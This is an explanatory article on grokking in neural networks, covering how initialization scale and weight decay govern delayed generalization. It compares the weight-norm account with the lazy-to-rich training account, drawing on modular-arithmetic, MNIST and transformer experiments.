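# How initialization scale and weight decay decide between memorizing and generalizing in grokking

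## What is grokking, and what are initialization scale and weight decay?

In grokking, a neural network fits its training data early, does badly on unseen data for a long time afterwards, and then generalizes. Accuracy usually improves on training data and new data at roughly the same time, and a practitioner who saw accuracy on new data stay flat for thousands of steps would stop the run. Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI described the pattern in *Grokking* (2022) and took its name from a verb in a Robert Heinlein novel.

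Two settings strongly affect grokking. Both act on a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Initialization scale sets how large the weights are at the start, and weight decay pulls them toward zero during training.

### Addition modulo a prime

The standard test case is addition modulo a prime number p, which means adding two whole numbers between 0 and p − 1, dividing the sum by p and keeping the remainder. With p = 97, 50 + 60 gives 13, because 110 exceeds 97 by 13. There are p² possible pairs, or 9,409 for p = 97, so the whole problem fits in a square table. Researchers train the network on a random fraction of the cells and test it on the rest. The network receives each number as an abstract symbol, so it isn't told that 51 follows 50. Power and colleagues compare filling in the missing cells to solving a Sudoku.

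Their best-known plot comes from a related task, division modulo 97. They trained a small transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) on half of the table. Training accuracy came close to 100% in under 1,000 steps, but test accuracy showed very little sign of generalization until 100,000 steps and needed close to a million to catch up. Most of their other experiments used weight decay, but they switched it off for this run to show how late generalization can begin. Later theories make it easy to forget that the most famous example of grokking had no weight decay.

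The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. Power and colleagues also tested another table, the composition of permutations of five objects. They found that when the training set contained about 25–30% of the cells, removing 1% of the training data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40–50% but hardly changed the time to fit the training set. With much larger training sets, the two accuracy curves run close together, so there is little grokking.

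Power and colleagues used the same permutation table to compare training methods, running each for up to 100,000 steps. Weight decay helped most. It more than halved the training data needed compared with most of the alternatives, which included added noise, dropout (randomly silencing parts of the network) and different learning rates. Pulling the weights toward their starting values instead of toward zero also helped, though less. They inferred that small weights suit such tasks, and that this explains part, but not all, of weight decay's benefit.

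### Weight norm, initialization scale and weight decay

The weight norm is the square root of the sum of all squared weights:

‖w‖ = √(w₁² + w₂² + … )

Training starts from random weights, whose size the software sets by default. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses "initialization scale" for a factor α that multiplies these weights, so a network with α = 8 starts with eight times the default weight norm. The output can grow much faster than the weights. In the two-layer network the paper analyzes, every term of the output is a product of three weights, so doubling all the weights multiplies the output by eight.

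Weight decay enters through the update rule. Plain gradient descent lowers the loss L, a measure of error on the training data, by moving the weights a short distance against its gradient, with the learning rate η setting the distance. One way to discourage large weights is to add an L2 penalty, (λ/2)‖w‖², to the loss. The gradient of the penalty is λw, and so each step becomes

w ← w − η(∇L(w) + λw) = (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L(w).

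The L2 penalty therefore multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ before taking the ordinary step, so it is the same procedure as weight decay under plain gradient descent.

They come apart for Adam, the optimizer in most grokking experiments. Adam divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been. If the penalty sits inside the loss, Adam rescales the pull toward zero along with everything else, and weights with large gradients decay less than the others. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, drew attention to this and proposed AdamW, which keeps the decay out of the rescaling. In PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw*, every step first multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ and then applies the Adam update. (Loshchilov and Hutter themselves write the factor as 1 − λ, so the same λ can mean different strengths in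 different places.)

With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, common values in this literature, weight decay multiplies the weights by 0.999 at each step. If the loss gradient were zero, the weight norm would halve in about 690 steps, and a network started at α = 8 would return to the default norm in about 2,080 steps, or (ln α)/(ηλ) steps in general. Real gradients counteract the decay, so this is a rough estimate at best. Still, *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) cites a theoretical result with the same dependence on α and λ, in which a network with large initial weights and small decay switches from one kind of solution to another after a time of order (1/λ) log α.

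### Two solutions that fit the same data

The transformer that Power and colleagues trained has about 400,000 weights outside its input layer, and the table it learns has fewer than 10,000 cells. Many settings of the weights reproduce the training cells perfectly. Some of these settings, called memorizing solutions, get almost all the other cells wrong. A generalizing solution also gets the unseen cells right. Training accuracy is 100% in both cases, so it cannot explain why a network would switch from a memorizing solution to a generalizing one.

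For modular addition the generalizing solution is known in unusual detail. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 113 × 113 table, using AdamW with η = 0.001 and λ = 1. It fitted the training set quickly and generalized after about 10,000 steps. They then took the finished network apart and found a circuit that turns addition into rotation around a circle:

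1. The input layer converts a and b into sines and cosines, sin(ωa), cos(ωa), sin(ωb) and cos(ωb), at a few frequencies ω, each a multiple of 2π/113.
2. The middle layers multiply these together to get the waves of the sum, using identities such as cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb).
3. The output layer gives every candidate answer c a logit, or raw score, built from cos(ω(a + b − c)). This cosine reaches its maximum when c is the right answer. Waves of different frequencies reinforce each other there and largely cancel elsewhere.

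The network used five frequencies, and a weighted sum of their cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in its logits. Deleting any one of the five from the logits raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%. The last result is evidence against the cosines being a by-product of some other mechanism.

Nanda and colleagues also measured when the circuit formed. They removed the five frequencies from the logits at successive points in training and checked when this began to hurt performance on the training data. For about the first 1,400 steps, the network memorized without using these frequencies. The circuit then formed gradually until about step 9,400, while test accuracy stayed low. Test accuracy jumped only in the next stage, which lasted until about step 14,000, as the remnants of memorization disappeared and the weight norm dropped sharply.

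The generalizing solution is a family of circuits, and not every network learns this exact one. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies Fourier features of the same general kind in two-layer networks without attention, and *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gives analytic formulas for weights of that type. But the number of frequencies varies with the architecture, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that changing the training settings can produce a different circuit for the same task.

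### Lazy and rich training

A different vocabulary describes the early solution by how training reached it. Write f(w, x) for the output of a network with weights w on input x. Close to the starting weights w₀, a first-order expansion approximates it:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x)·(w − w₀)

The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) lists how much the output on x changes when each weight moves slightly. The linear approximation holds for any smooth network when the weights move very little. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, gave the name lazy training to the more surprising case in which it stays accurate until training stops. The network is then a linear model in its weights. The entries of ∇f(w₀, x) are its features, and training changes how much each feature counts but not the features themselves. In rich training, the features change to suit the task.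 The five waves in Nanda's network are an example, since a random input layer would not be expected to concentrate on five frequencies.

Chizat and colleagues showed that laziness comes from scale, and that very wide networks are only one example of it. Larger starting weights can also make a network lazy, provided its initial output stays bounded. In their two-layer experiments, generalization got worse as the starting weights grew, until it leveled off at the performance of the linear model. *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (Karkada, 2024) describes the two regimes as the ends of a continuum, so a network can be more or less lazy. It can also start near one end and move away from it during training.

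To see what a lazy network does on unseen inputs, take one gradient step on a training example x′ where the output is too high by an amount e. With squared loss, the weights move by −ηe∇f(w₀, x′). Put this into the expansion, and the output on any other input x moves by −ηe·K(x, x′), where

K(x, x′) = ∇f(w₀, x)·∇f(w₀, x′).

This K is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. It measures how similarly the network's outputs on two inputs respond to a small change in the weights. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced it and proved that it stays constant throughout training in the limit of infinitely wide layers.

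Correcting a lazy network's output on one training example also changes its output on inputs that are similar under the kernel. The network would act like a lookup table, where correcting one cell leaves all the others unchanged, only if K were zero for any two different inputs. Its final prediction is the initial output plus a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. If the kernel's measure of similarity suits the task, the network can generalize very well, and without a delay. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the "memorizing" solutions in grokking are just what early lazy training produces on tasks that the initial kernel suits badly.

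Modular addition is such a task, and Mohamadi and colleagues proved a version of this claim. Random starting weights are drawn the same way for all p symbols. A kernel computed from them is therefore no better suited to the true addition table than to one with randomly relabeled rows, columns and answers, and no fixed kernel can do well on all of those tables from a small sample. Unless the training set contains at least some constant fraction of all pairs, the expected squared error over the full table is at least half that of a network that always outputs zero. Yet a wide enough network can fit the training set perfectly with the same kind of kernel. The theorem concerns squared error, and they leave open whether accuracy must also be poor. The high error comes from combining the symmetry between symbols with features that training cannot change, not from the symmetry alone, which full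 gradient descent on the network shares.

Their measurements agree with this picture. The NTK barely changed before the network had fitted its training data, then changed drastically. But a long delay alone is not evidence of feature learning. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* that several linear models also grok, even though their features are fixed by construction.

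### The final solution or only its timing?

Initialization scale and weight decay might determine which solution a network ends with, so that a run with the wrong settings would never generalize, however long it trained. Or they might determine only how long the network takes to generalize, in which case longer training would make up for poor settings.

The basic experiments do not settle whether weight decay affects only when a network generalizes or also whether it does. Nanda and colleagues found that networks took much longer to grok with weaker decay, which suggests an effect on timing. But their networks did not grok at all without decay or other regularization, which suggests an effect on the final solution. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports the same contrast when training on 30% of the data, with grokking at a decay of 1.0 and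 none by the end of training without decay. Longer training might have changed that result, since the division run of Power and colleagues generalized without decay after close to a million steps. Pracher and colleagues find both kinds of effect on modular addition. Over a wide range, the delay is proportional to 1/(ηλ), but decay above a critical strength stops the network from generalizing, and still stronger decay stops it from fitting the training data.

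The rival explanations also propose different causes. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) attributes grokking to the weight norm and to how differently training and test loss depend on it. Kumar and colleagues attribute it to the transition from lazy to rich training, which they observe even in networks whose weight norm rises. A third explanation is based on circuit efficiency, the size of the logits a circuit produces for a given weight norm. Controlling the weight norm directly should control grokking if the norm is a cause, but if it is a symptom of something else, such as how lazily the network trains, it should be possible to change the delay without changing the norm.

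## Why does starting with large weights delay generalization?

A network that starts with large weights can fit its training data without shrinking them. Once it has fitted the data, the gradient of the training loss almost vanishes. If the solutions that generalize have smaller weights, only weight decay still moves the network toward them, and weight decay is slow. Liu and colleagues explain grokking this way. Their explanation gives a formula for the delay, and it led them to induce grokking in tasks that normally don't show it.

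### The L and the U

To compare networks by weight norm alone, Liu and colleagues define a reduced loss. For each norm r, take the weights that fit the training data best among all weights of that norm:

L̃(r) = the minimum of L(w) over all w with ‖w‖ = r

The reduced test loss is the test loss of the weights that minimize training loss at a given norm, not the lowest test loss possible at that norm. In practice, these weights are approximated by multiplying a standard initialization by α and training the network with its norm held fixed. This is repeated for many values of α.

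The reduced training loss looks like an L when plotted against the norm. A network with very small weights produces outputs too small to match the data, so its loss is high. The loss falls as the norm grows, gets close to zero at a critical norm w_c, and stays close to zero beyond it. The reduced test loss looks like a U. It falls with the training loss up to w_c, since a network that cannot fit the training data also does badly on new data. Beyond w_c it rises, because large weights let the output vary sharply between one training example and the next.

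The training and test loss curves differ only at weight norms above w_c, where a large initialization starts the network. If a network starts below w_c, the training loss is steep, so the norm grows quickly and the training and test losses fall together.

Liu's blog post *A Good ML Theory is Like Physics* explains that he chose the weight norm because he wanted a measure of how much a network can memorize. The number of weights was unsuitable because it never changes during training. In the run he plots, the norm rose as the network overfitted, within about the first 100 steps, and fell as it generalized, between about 5,000 and 10,000 steps.

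Liu and colleagues call the region around w_c the Goldilocks zone, a term from *The Goldilocks zone* (Fort and Scherlis, 2018), where it means something different. Fort and Scherlis measured the curvature of the loss at random points, before any training, on images of digits and everyday objects. They used the term for a range of norms where the loss curves upward in nearly every randomly chosen direction. Standard initializations fall inside this range. The amount of upward curvature was uncorrelated with accuracy, so they took it as a sign of a good place to start training rather than a good place to finish.

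The results of one of their experiments do look like the U. They trained networks at a fixed norm, and validation accuracy was good only near the norm of a standard initialization. But they let each network move only within a small random subspace of its weights, so accuracy may have been poor at other norms because the networks couldn't fit the training data. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that generalizing solutions have a particular norm.

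### How long the norm takes to shrink

The delay follows from the shape of the L. Liu (2023), in *Physics of deep learning*, a set of lecture slides, writes the change in the norm as the sum of two effects:

d‖w‖/dt = −λ‖w‖ − dL̃/dr

The first term is weight decay and the second is the slope of the reduced training loss. To the right of w_c the curve is flat, so the second term is zero and the norm shrinks exponentially:

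‖w(t)‖ = ‖w₀‖e^(−λt)

The network reaches the critical norm when the right-hand side equals w_c, which gives

t ≈ ln(‖w₀‖/w_c)/λ.

The number of training steps is t/η, as in the earlier estimate of how fast weight decay alone shrinks the weights. This count includes the steps the network takes to fit its training data, but in grokking those are a small part of the total.

The delay is proportional to 1/λ but depends only logarithmically on the size of the starting weights. Suppose a network starts at three times the critical norm, with η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1. Since ln 3 is about 1.1, t is about 11, or 11,000 steps. Cutting λ to 0.01 raises this to 110,000 steps. At the original λ, doubling the starting norm adds only ln 2/(ηλ), or about 6,900 steps.

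If the weight decay strength λ is positive but not so high that the network can't fit its data, initialization scale affects only when the network generalizes, because every network eventually reaches w_c. Without weight decay, weights that start too large stay too large, so initialization scale determines whether the network generalizes at all.

The flat part of the L is an idealization that fits squared error better than cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Squared error can reach zero at a finite norm, but cross-entropy keeps falling as the logits grow. Its gradient therefore keeps pushing the weights to grow while weight decay shrinks them, so the norm falls more slowly than the formula implies.

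### A test with a known answer

Liu and colleagues first tested the idea on a problem they knew had a good solution. They trained one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a randomly initialized network, the teacher, from 100 samples. Both had five inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and five outputs. The teacher's weights were of standard size, so a perfect solution existed at the standard norm. The student's initial weights were a different random draw multiplied by α = 0.5 or 2, and λ was 0, 0.03 or 1.

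The network failed to generalize only when it started with large weights and had no weight decay. With decay, the network that started with large weights generalized late, after a time proportional to 1/λ. If w_c is close to the teacher's norm, the formula gives a delay 33 times as long at λ = 0.03 as at λ = 1.

Vysogorets, Dawid and Kempe (2024), in *Deconstructing the Goldilocks Zone of Neural Network Initialization*, found a similar failure on a standard set of clothing images. They trained a fully connected network from greatly enlarged initial weights, without weight decay, for up to 20,000 passes through the data. The network fitted the training images perfectly, but its test accuracy leveled off at 75%, about ten points below that of the same network with standard initial weights. Neither experiment rules out that longer training would have led to generalization.

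The predicted delay also has the right order of magnitude on modular addition. In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network on 40% of the table for p = 97, using plain gradient descent with learning rate η = 0.002 and weight decay λ = 0.0001. At these settings, decay alone takes 5 million steps to shrink the weights by a factor of e (about 2.7). The network fitted its training data within a million steps, and test accuracy jumped after about 10 million. Raising the initialization scale α from 1 to 100 delayed the jump. Stronger decay made the jump happen earlier, until the decay was strong enough to ruin the fit to the training data. They set the output layer to zero at the start so that a large α would not also produce huge random outputs.

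However, any explanation in which weight decay is the slow process would predict a delay of roughly 1/λ, so the 1/λ law does not show that the norm has to reach a threshold. Lyu and colleagues derive a switching time of the same form from the training dynamics, without assuming that generalizing solutions have a special norm.

### Grokking on images, reviews and molecules

Ordinary tasks rarely show grokking. On Liu and colleagues' account, that is because a standard initialization already puts the network close to w_c, and a larger one should produce a delay. They tried this on three kinds of data:

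- For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they trained on only 1,000 images and enlarged the starting weights.
- For IMDb, where the task is to tell positive from negative film reviews, they used a recurrent network, which reads text word by word, with α = 6.
- For QM9, a database of small organic molecules, they used a network that operates on graphs of atoms, with α = 3 and no weight decay.

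Generalization came late in all three set-ups. *Grokfast* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2024) later reused them to test a method for speeding up grokking, and the networks trained without that method showed the delays again. The result is therefore reproducible, but the effects are much less striking than on arithmetic. Lee and colleagues' MNIST network ended at 89.8% test accuracy, whereas networks on modular arithmetic typically go from near chance to nearly 100%. On QM9, the network predicts a numerical property of a molecule, so the evidence is a late fall in test loss rather than a rise in accuracy. The effect also depends on the loss function. The main MNIST experiment used squared error, and when Liu and colleagues switched to cross-entropy, they needed α = 100 and still got a weaker effect.

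The QM9 result also doesn't fit the formula well. With λ = 0, the predicted delay is infinite, yet the test loss fell. Something other than explicit weight decay must have moved the network to a better solution, and the L and U curves don't show what it was.

These experiments show that a large initialization can delay generalization on tasks that otherwise show no delay. They don't show that the larger weight norm itself causes the delay, because enlarging the weights also enlarges the network's outputs and affects how much its features change during training.

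### Why arithmetic groks from a standard start

Networks trained on modular arithmetic grok even without enlarged initial weights. If large weights cause the delay, the standard initialization must already be too large for this task. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference between modular arithmetic and tasks that need enlarged weights to how the network represents its inputs.

Two images of the same digit usually share many pixel values, so an image classifier's inputs already contain useful structure. The symbols in the addition table have no such structure. The network starts by assigning each symbol a random list of numbers, called its embedding, and training has to arrange these embeddings. Liu's slides use ordinary addition to show how a good arrangement helps. Suppose the network adds the embeddings of its two inputs, such as E₅ and E₉ for 5 and 9, before working out the answer.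 If E₅ + E₉ = E₆ + E₈, a network that has learned 5 + 9 = 14 will also answer 14 for 6 + 8, even if it has never seen that pair.

Random embeddings have no such coincidences, so the network has to fit each training pair separately. This takes a more irregular function, and therefore a larger weight norm, than good embeddings require. The standard initialization is large enough to fit the training pairs with poor embeddings, and the network does this first. As weight decay lowers the norm, the network can no longer fit the data with poor embeddings, so the embeddings have to become more orderly.

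In the slides, Liu also adds a term to the travel time that shrinks as the training set grows. This accounts for why Power and colleagues saw a shorter delay with more data.

If the standard initial weights are too large, smaller ones should remove grokking. Liu and colleagues scaled them to 0.8 times their standard size and kept their norm constant by rescaling after every step. Test accuracy then rose at almost the same time as training accuracy.

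This is their best evidence that the norm matters, because they controlled it directly instead of watching it change. But the intervention changed both the size of the starting weights and the norm during the rest of training. Smaller starting weights can also make a network less lazy, so the result fits Kumar and colleagues' explanation too. Later experiments change the norm more selectively.

### Does the norm fall to a threshold?

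If networks generalize when they reach w_c, the weight norm should fall before test accuracy rises, and similar networks should generalize at similar norms. Several groups have measured this.

*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tracks the weight norm in 20 runs, 14 of which had a real delay between memorizing the training data and generalizing. In all 14, the norm was lower when the network generalized than when it memorized. Networks whose norm fell faster generalized sooner. But the norm at memorization did not predict when a network would generalize (the rank correlation was 0.06). This is only weak evidence against the formula, because the formula contains only the logarithm of that norm, and w_c may differ between runs with different widths and tasks.

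*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports more direct support for a threshold. Five networks of the same width generalized at similar weight norms, with a spread of about 15% around the mean. Changing the activation function, the nonlinear step between layers, altered how fast the norm fell but not the norm at which the networks generalized. However, all of them generalized late in the decline, when the norm was leveling off. Anything that happened late in training would have happened at about that norm, so the small spread is weaker evidence for a threshold than it appears.

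*Deep Grokking* (2024) also provides evidence against using the weight norm as an indicator of generalization. Two networks of equal depth, trained on different amounts of data, had largely overlapping norm curves but generalized very differently. Liu could reply that the amount of data changes the norm a network needs to generalize, but then the norm alone would not be enough to tell whether a network has generalized.

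The hardest result to reconcile with the account comes from MNIST. In *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, Jiang, Voronin and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment at α = 8 with three training methods: AdamW, Adam, and one that uses the loss's curvature to choose its steps. Generalization came late with all three, but the norm rose, fell or stayed level depending on the method. The curvature-based method shortened the delay but ended at a lower test accuracy. Grokking does not require a falling norm, even in a task where Liu and colleagues had used a large norm to induce it.

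*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) describes earlier evidence for a norm threshold as purely observational. That description is accurate for most of the measurements but slightly too strong, given the run at 0.8 times the standard norm.

### The same classifier at any norm

Lyu and colleagues raise a more basic objection: why should there be a special norm at all? Many standard networks are homogeneous, which means that multiplying all their weights by a positive number c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c:

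f(cw, x) = c^L f(w, x)

Here L is the number of layers. This holds, for example, for fully connected networks without bias terms (constants added in each layer) and with ReLU activations, which set negative numbers to zero and leave positive ones unchanged. A classifier chooses the answer with the largest logit, and multiplying every logit by the same positive number doesn't change which one is largest. Tripling the weights of a network that generalizes at norm w_c therefore triples its norm without changing its test accuracy. Every classifier that exists at one norm exists at all others, so a large norm cannot prevent a network from expressing the generalizing solution.

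A large weight norm doesn't force a network to overfit, even with squared error, which Liu and colleagues mostly used and which depends on the size of the output. Tripling all the weights of a three-layer ReLU network would make its outputs 27 times too large, but tripling the weights of one layer and dividing those of the next by three changes the norm while leaving the output exactly the same. Rescaling layers in this way can give a function any norm above some minimum. With squared error, too small a norm can therefore stop a network from fitting the data, which explains the left side of both curves.

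The right side of the U must therefore come from training. Many large-norm solutions fit the training data, and some of them generalize, but gradient descent started from large random weights tends to find one that does not. The U correctly describes what Liu and colleagues measured, but it does not explain why training finds such a solution at large norms.

Vysogorets and colleagues show that two networks with very different norms can train identically. Multiplying the starting weights of a homogeneous three-layer network by 8 makes its logits 8³ = 512 times as large. If the logits are then divided by 512 before computing the cross-entropy loss, and the learning rate is multiplied by 64, the enlarged network makes the same predictions as the original at every step of plain gradient descent, while its weight norm stays eight times as large. The same holds with weight decay if λ is also divided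 by 64, which leaves ηλ unchanged.

Both networks then generalize after the same number of steps. The delay formula matches this result only if the critical norm w_c is also eight times as large for the enlarged network. The critical norm therefore depends on how strongly the output is scaled before it enters the loss, as well as on the task and the architecture.

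## Is large initialization one of several ways to make a network learn lazily?

Kumar and colleagues attribute delayed generalization to lazy learning, which large starting weights cause. The network first fits the training data with its random initial features, and it generalizes only after those features change. The weight norm itself may not cause the delay, since two networks with very different norms can train identically. If laziness is the cause, other ways of making a network lazy should also delay generalization, even when the starting weights stay the same.

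### Four ways to make a network lazy

Kumar and colleagues list four changes that push a network toward lazy training: larger starting weights, greater width, smaller training labels, and a larger output scale s, a fixed factor that multiplies the network's output. A toy model in *Position* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows what they have in common. The network has a single input x and p hidden units, each with an input weight aᵢ and an output weight bᵢ:

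f(x) = s·x·(a₁b₁ + … + a_p b_p)

The target is Sx. Suppose every weight starts at α or −α at random. Each product aᵢbᵢ then starts at α² or −α², and the products largely cancel. To fit the target, training has to shift the output by about Sx. If the units share the work equally, each product changes by S/(sp), which is a fraction

S/(sα²p)

of its starting size. When this fraction is tiny, no weight moves far and training is lazy. Raising s, α or p makes it smaller, and so does lowering S. The effect of width depends on a convention, however. Many networks divide the output by √p, and the fraction still shrinks as they get wider. If they divide by p instead, width drops out.

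The output of a two-layer network depends on the product of weights from both layers, so doubling all the starting weights should make the network as lazy as quadrupling its output scale. Kumar and colleagues tested this in two-layer networks by varying the output scale s and the initialization scale α. The relative distance that the weights moved and the final test loss depended mainly on sα².

A large s would also magnify the network's random initial output, so that output is subtracted from the network. The learning rate is also divided by s². With squared loss, scaling the output by s makes the gradient s times as large and the output s times as sensitive to each weight change, so the output would otherwise move s² times as fast.

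### A task that needs new features

To see how laziness could produce a delay, Kumar and colleagues studied a problem simple enough to work out on paper. The input x is a list of D independent Gaussian numbers, each with variance 1/D. The network has N hidden units, and only their input weights wᵢ change during training:

f(w, x) = (s/N) Σ φ(wᵢ·x), where φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h²

The target y(x) = ½(β·x)² depends on x only through its component along β. The constant ε sets how strongly each unit responds to the square of its input.

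The output depends on the weights only through their average, w̄, and the average M of the D × D matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ:

f = s w̄·x + (sε/2) xᵀMx

A perfect solution has w̄ = 0 and M = ββᵀ/(sε). All the weight vectors then lie along β, half pointing one way and half the other. A wide network starts with w̄ ≈ 0 and M close to the identity matrix, which favors no direction.

If the network stays lazy, it has to fit the target with its initial kernel, K(x, x′) = x·x′ + ε²(x·x′)². Kernel regression needs roughly 1/λ training examples to learn an eigenfunction of the kernel with eigenvalue λ. Linear functions have eigenvalue 1/D, and quadratic functions such as x₁x₂ have eigenvalue 2ε²/D² (the paper's main text has 2ε/D², but the derivation gives ε²). The lazy network therefore needs on the order of D² examples to learn the target.

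Counting coefficients gives the same answer. A quadratic function of 100 inputs has 5,050 coefficients, and a kernel that treats all directions alike has to estimate all of them. A network that can change its features only has to find the 100 numbers in β. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier results that two-layer networks can learn such targets from a number of examples proportional to D, the number of inputs, at least when every training step uses fresh data. With a training set between D and D² in size, the network can generalize only by learning features, so it generalizes late if it learns them late.

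The test loss splits into three parts:

[(|β|² − sε Tr M)/(2D)]² + ‖sεM − ββᵀ‖²/(2D²) + s²|w̄|²/D

The first part is large when the weights have the wrong overall size, and the second is large when they point in the wrong directions. The third measures the linear part of the network's output, which should be zero because the target has no linear part.

In the run that grokked, the linear part grew first. Linear functions are the easiest to learn with the initial kernel, and they can fit much of a small training set even when they predict poorly on other data. The training loss therefore fell while the test loss rose. After about 1,000 to 2,000 steps, the weights began to align with β, the linear part shrank, and the test loss fell. Kumar and colleagues used plain gradient descent without weight decay, and the weight norm rose during training.

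The amount of data also mattered. With 50 examples, the linear part never went away and the network failed to generalize. With 120, it grokked, and with 500, the test loss fell along with the training loss.

### Output scale and the match between kernel and task

Without weight decay, making the network lazier by raising s lengthened the delay before it generalized in this problem. It also made the final test loss worse, because a very lazy network stays close to the kernel solution. A network that reaches zero training loss while still lazy has no gradient left to change its features.

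Lowering ε, which makes the initial kernel worse at quadratic functions, also lengthened the delay but improved the final test loss. Bad initial features can help because they force the network to learn better ones. In lazy training with squared loss, the weights move a squared distance of about yᵀK⁻¹y, where y is the vector of training labels and K is the kernel evaluated on every pair of training inputs. When the labels follow patterns that the kernel represents weakly, the weights have to move so far that the linear approximation is no longer accurate.

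For tasks without a convenient ε, Kumar and colleagues measure the match between kernel and task by

yᵀKy/(‖K‖ ‖y‖²),

calculated on test data. It is high when inputs that the kernel treats as similar have similar labels. They tested its effect by keeping a set of random inputs and replacing the labels with one of the eigenvectors of the initial kernel matrix. When they used the top eigenvector, the network generalized at once. With the 70th it grokked, and with the 100th it did not generalize at all from that amount of data. This is better evidence than the experiment with ε, which changes the network as well as the match, because here only the labels differ.

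From these experiments they conclude that grokking arises when three conditions hold together:

- The labels match the top eigenvectors of the initial NTK poorly.
- The training set is large enough for the network to generalize eventually, but not so large that training and test loss fall together.
- The network starts out lazy.

### Grokking while the norm rises

Kumar and colleagues also trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden units on 90% of the addition table for p = 23. They used squared loss and plain gradient descent, again with no weight decay. The weight norm rose during training, and the network still generalized late. The L and U curves do not explain this run, because a network that started above the critical norm would have generalized only after its norm fell, and in one that started below it, training and test loss would have fallen together.

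In a run of this kind, training accuracy reached 100% after about 2,000 steps and the network generalized after 3,000 to 4,000. That delay is short by the standards of this literature, but the result still shows that late generalization is possible without a falling norm. The run also suggests how a network can leave the lazy regime without weight decay. When training accuracy reached 100%, the training loss was still about 0.06 and kept falling toward zero, so there was still a gradient to change the features.

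In other experiments, Kumar and colleagues kept the starting weights fixed and varied only the output scale, s. On MNIST with enlarged weights, the delay shrank gradually as s decreased and disappeared at s = 0.0001. On the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied, the delay disappeared at s = 0.15 and grew at larger values. Liu and colleagues could explain these results by letting the critical norm depend on the output scale, but the laziness explanation predicts them directly.

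Weight decay also matters in the laziness account, because the NTK stays fixed only if the weights move in a coordinated way, and weight decay disrupts this by shrinking all of them. Kumar and colleagues cite a proof by Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari that weight decay changes the NTK at a rate proportional to λ, which would explain why the delay is proportional to 1/λ. If so, laziness and weight decay should have opposite effects on the delay. In the transformer, raising λ from 1 to 5 at s = 0.5 removed the delay, and then raising s to 1.4 brought it back.

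### The balance between layers

A network's overall scale does not fully determine how lazily it learns. In *Get rich quick*, Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when one layer starts with larger weights than another. For example, a hidden ReLU unit might contribute a·max(0, w·x) to the output. If the direction of w is fixed, the unit computes the same function with a = 2 and |w| = 1 as with a = 1 and |w| = 2, and its weight norm is √5 in both cases.

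They learn differently, however. The gradient for w is proportional to a, so it is twice as large in the first unit. Because w is also half as long there, a small training step turns it four times as far. Turning w changes which inputs activate the unit, and therefore the network's features. The difference a² − |w|² stays constant under gradient descent with very small steps, equal learning rates and no weight decay, so training doesn't remove the imbalance.

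Kunin and colleagues found that linear networks learn features quickly only when their layers are balanced. In ReLU networks with a small overall scale, larger weights in the later layer speed up feature learning, while larger weights in the earlier layer lead to lazy training. If a network with larger weights in the earlier layer has too few units to fit the data lazily, it starts learning features after a delay that depends on the imbalance. They also report that larger weights in the later layer shortened the time to grokking on modular arithmetic in a network that Nam and colleagues describe as a transformer. A large total weight norm can therefore go with fast or slow feature learning, depending on which layer contributes most of it.

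### Output scale in transformers

Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, dispute the evidence from transformers. They argue that dividing the learning rate by s² is the right correction for squared loss and plain gradient descent, but the transformer uses cross-entropy and AdamW. AdamW already cancels most of the effect of s on the gradient when it rescales the steps.

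Dividing the learning rate by s² then overcorrects. At s = 0.15, it makes both the learning rate and ηλ, the weight decay per step, about 44 times as large. Singh and colleagues confirmed in separate runs that raising either setting speeds up generalization by itself.

They then varied the output scale. When they divided the learning rate by s², a larger output scale delayed generalization, as Kumar and colleagues had found. But networks with a larger output scale generalized sooner when the learning rate was fixed at 0.001. Singh and colleagues attribute this reversal to the way cross-entropy turns logits into probabilities. Multiplying the logits by a larger number makes the probabilities more extreme, which changes training for reasons unrelated to laziness.

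The test of laziness against weight decay may have the same flaw. If Kumar and colleagues applied their learning-rate rule there, raising s from 0.5 to 1.4 divided ηλ by 7.8, which more than cancelled the fivefold increase in λ. Weaker decay alone could then explain why the delay came back.

This objection doesn't apply to the polynomial problem or the p = 23 run, because both use squared loss and plain gradient descent. It is less clear whether it applies to the MNIST experiment, where Liu and colleagues combined squared loss with AdamW.

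Singh and colleagues also question whether the transformer is ever lazy. They measured the effective rank of the activations that feed its output layer, which is roughly the number of independent directions those activations occupy. The rank kept changing throughout training, so they conclude that the transformer learns features from the start. Kumar and colleagues had seen a sign of this when the transformer's loss soon departed from that of its linear approximation, even though the network went on to grok. They call the move from lazy to rich training "sufficient but not necessary" for grokking.

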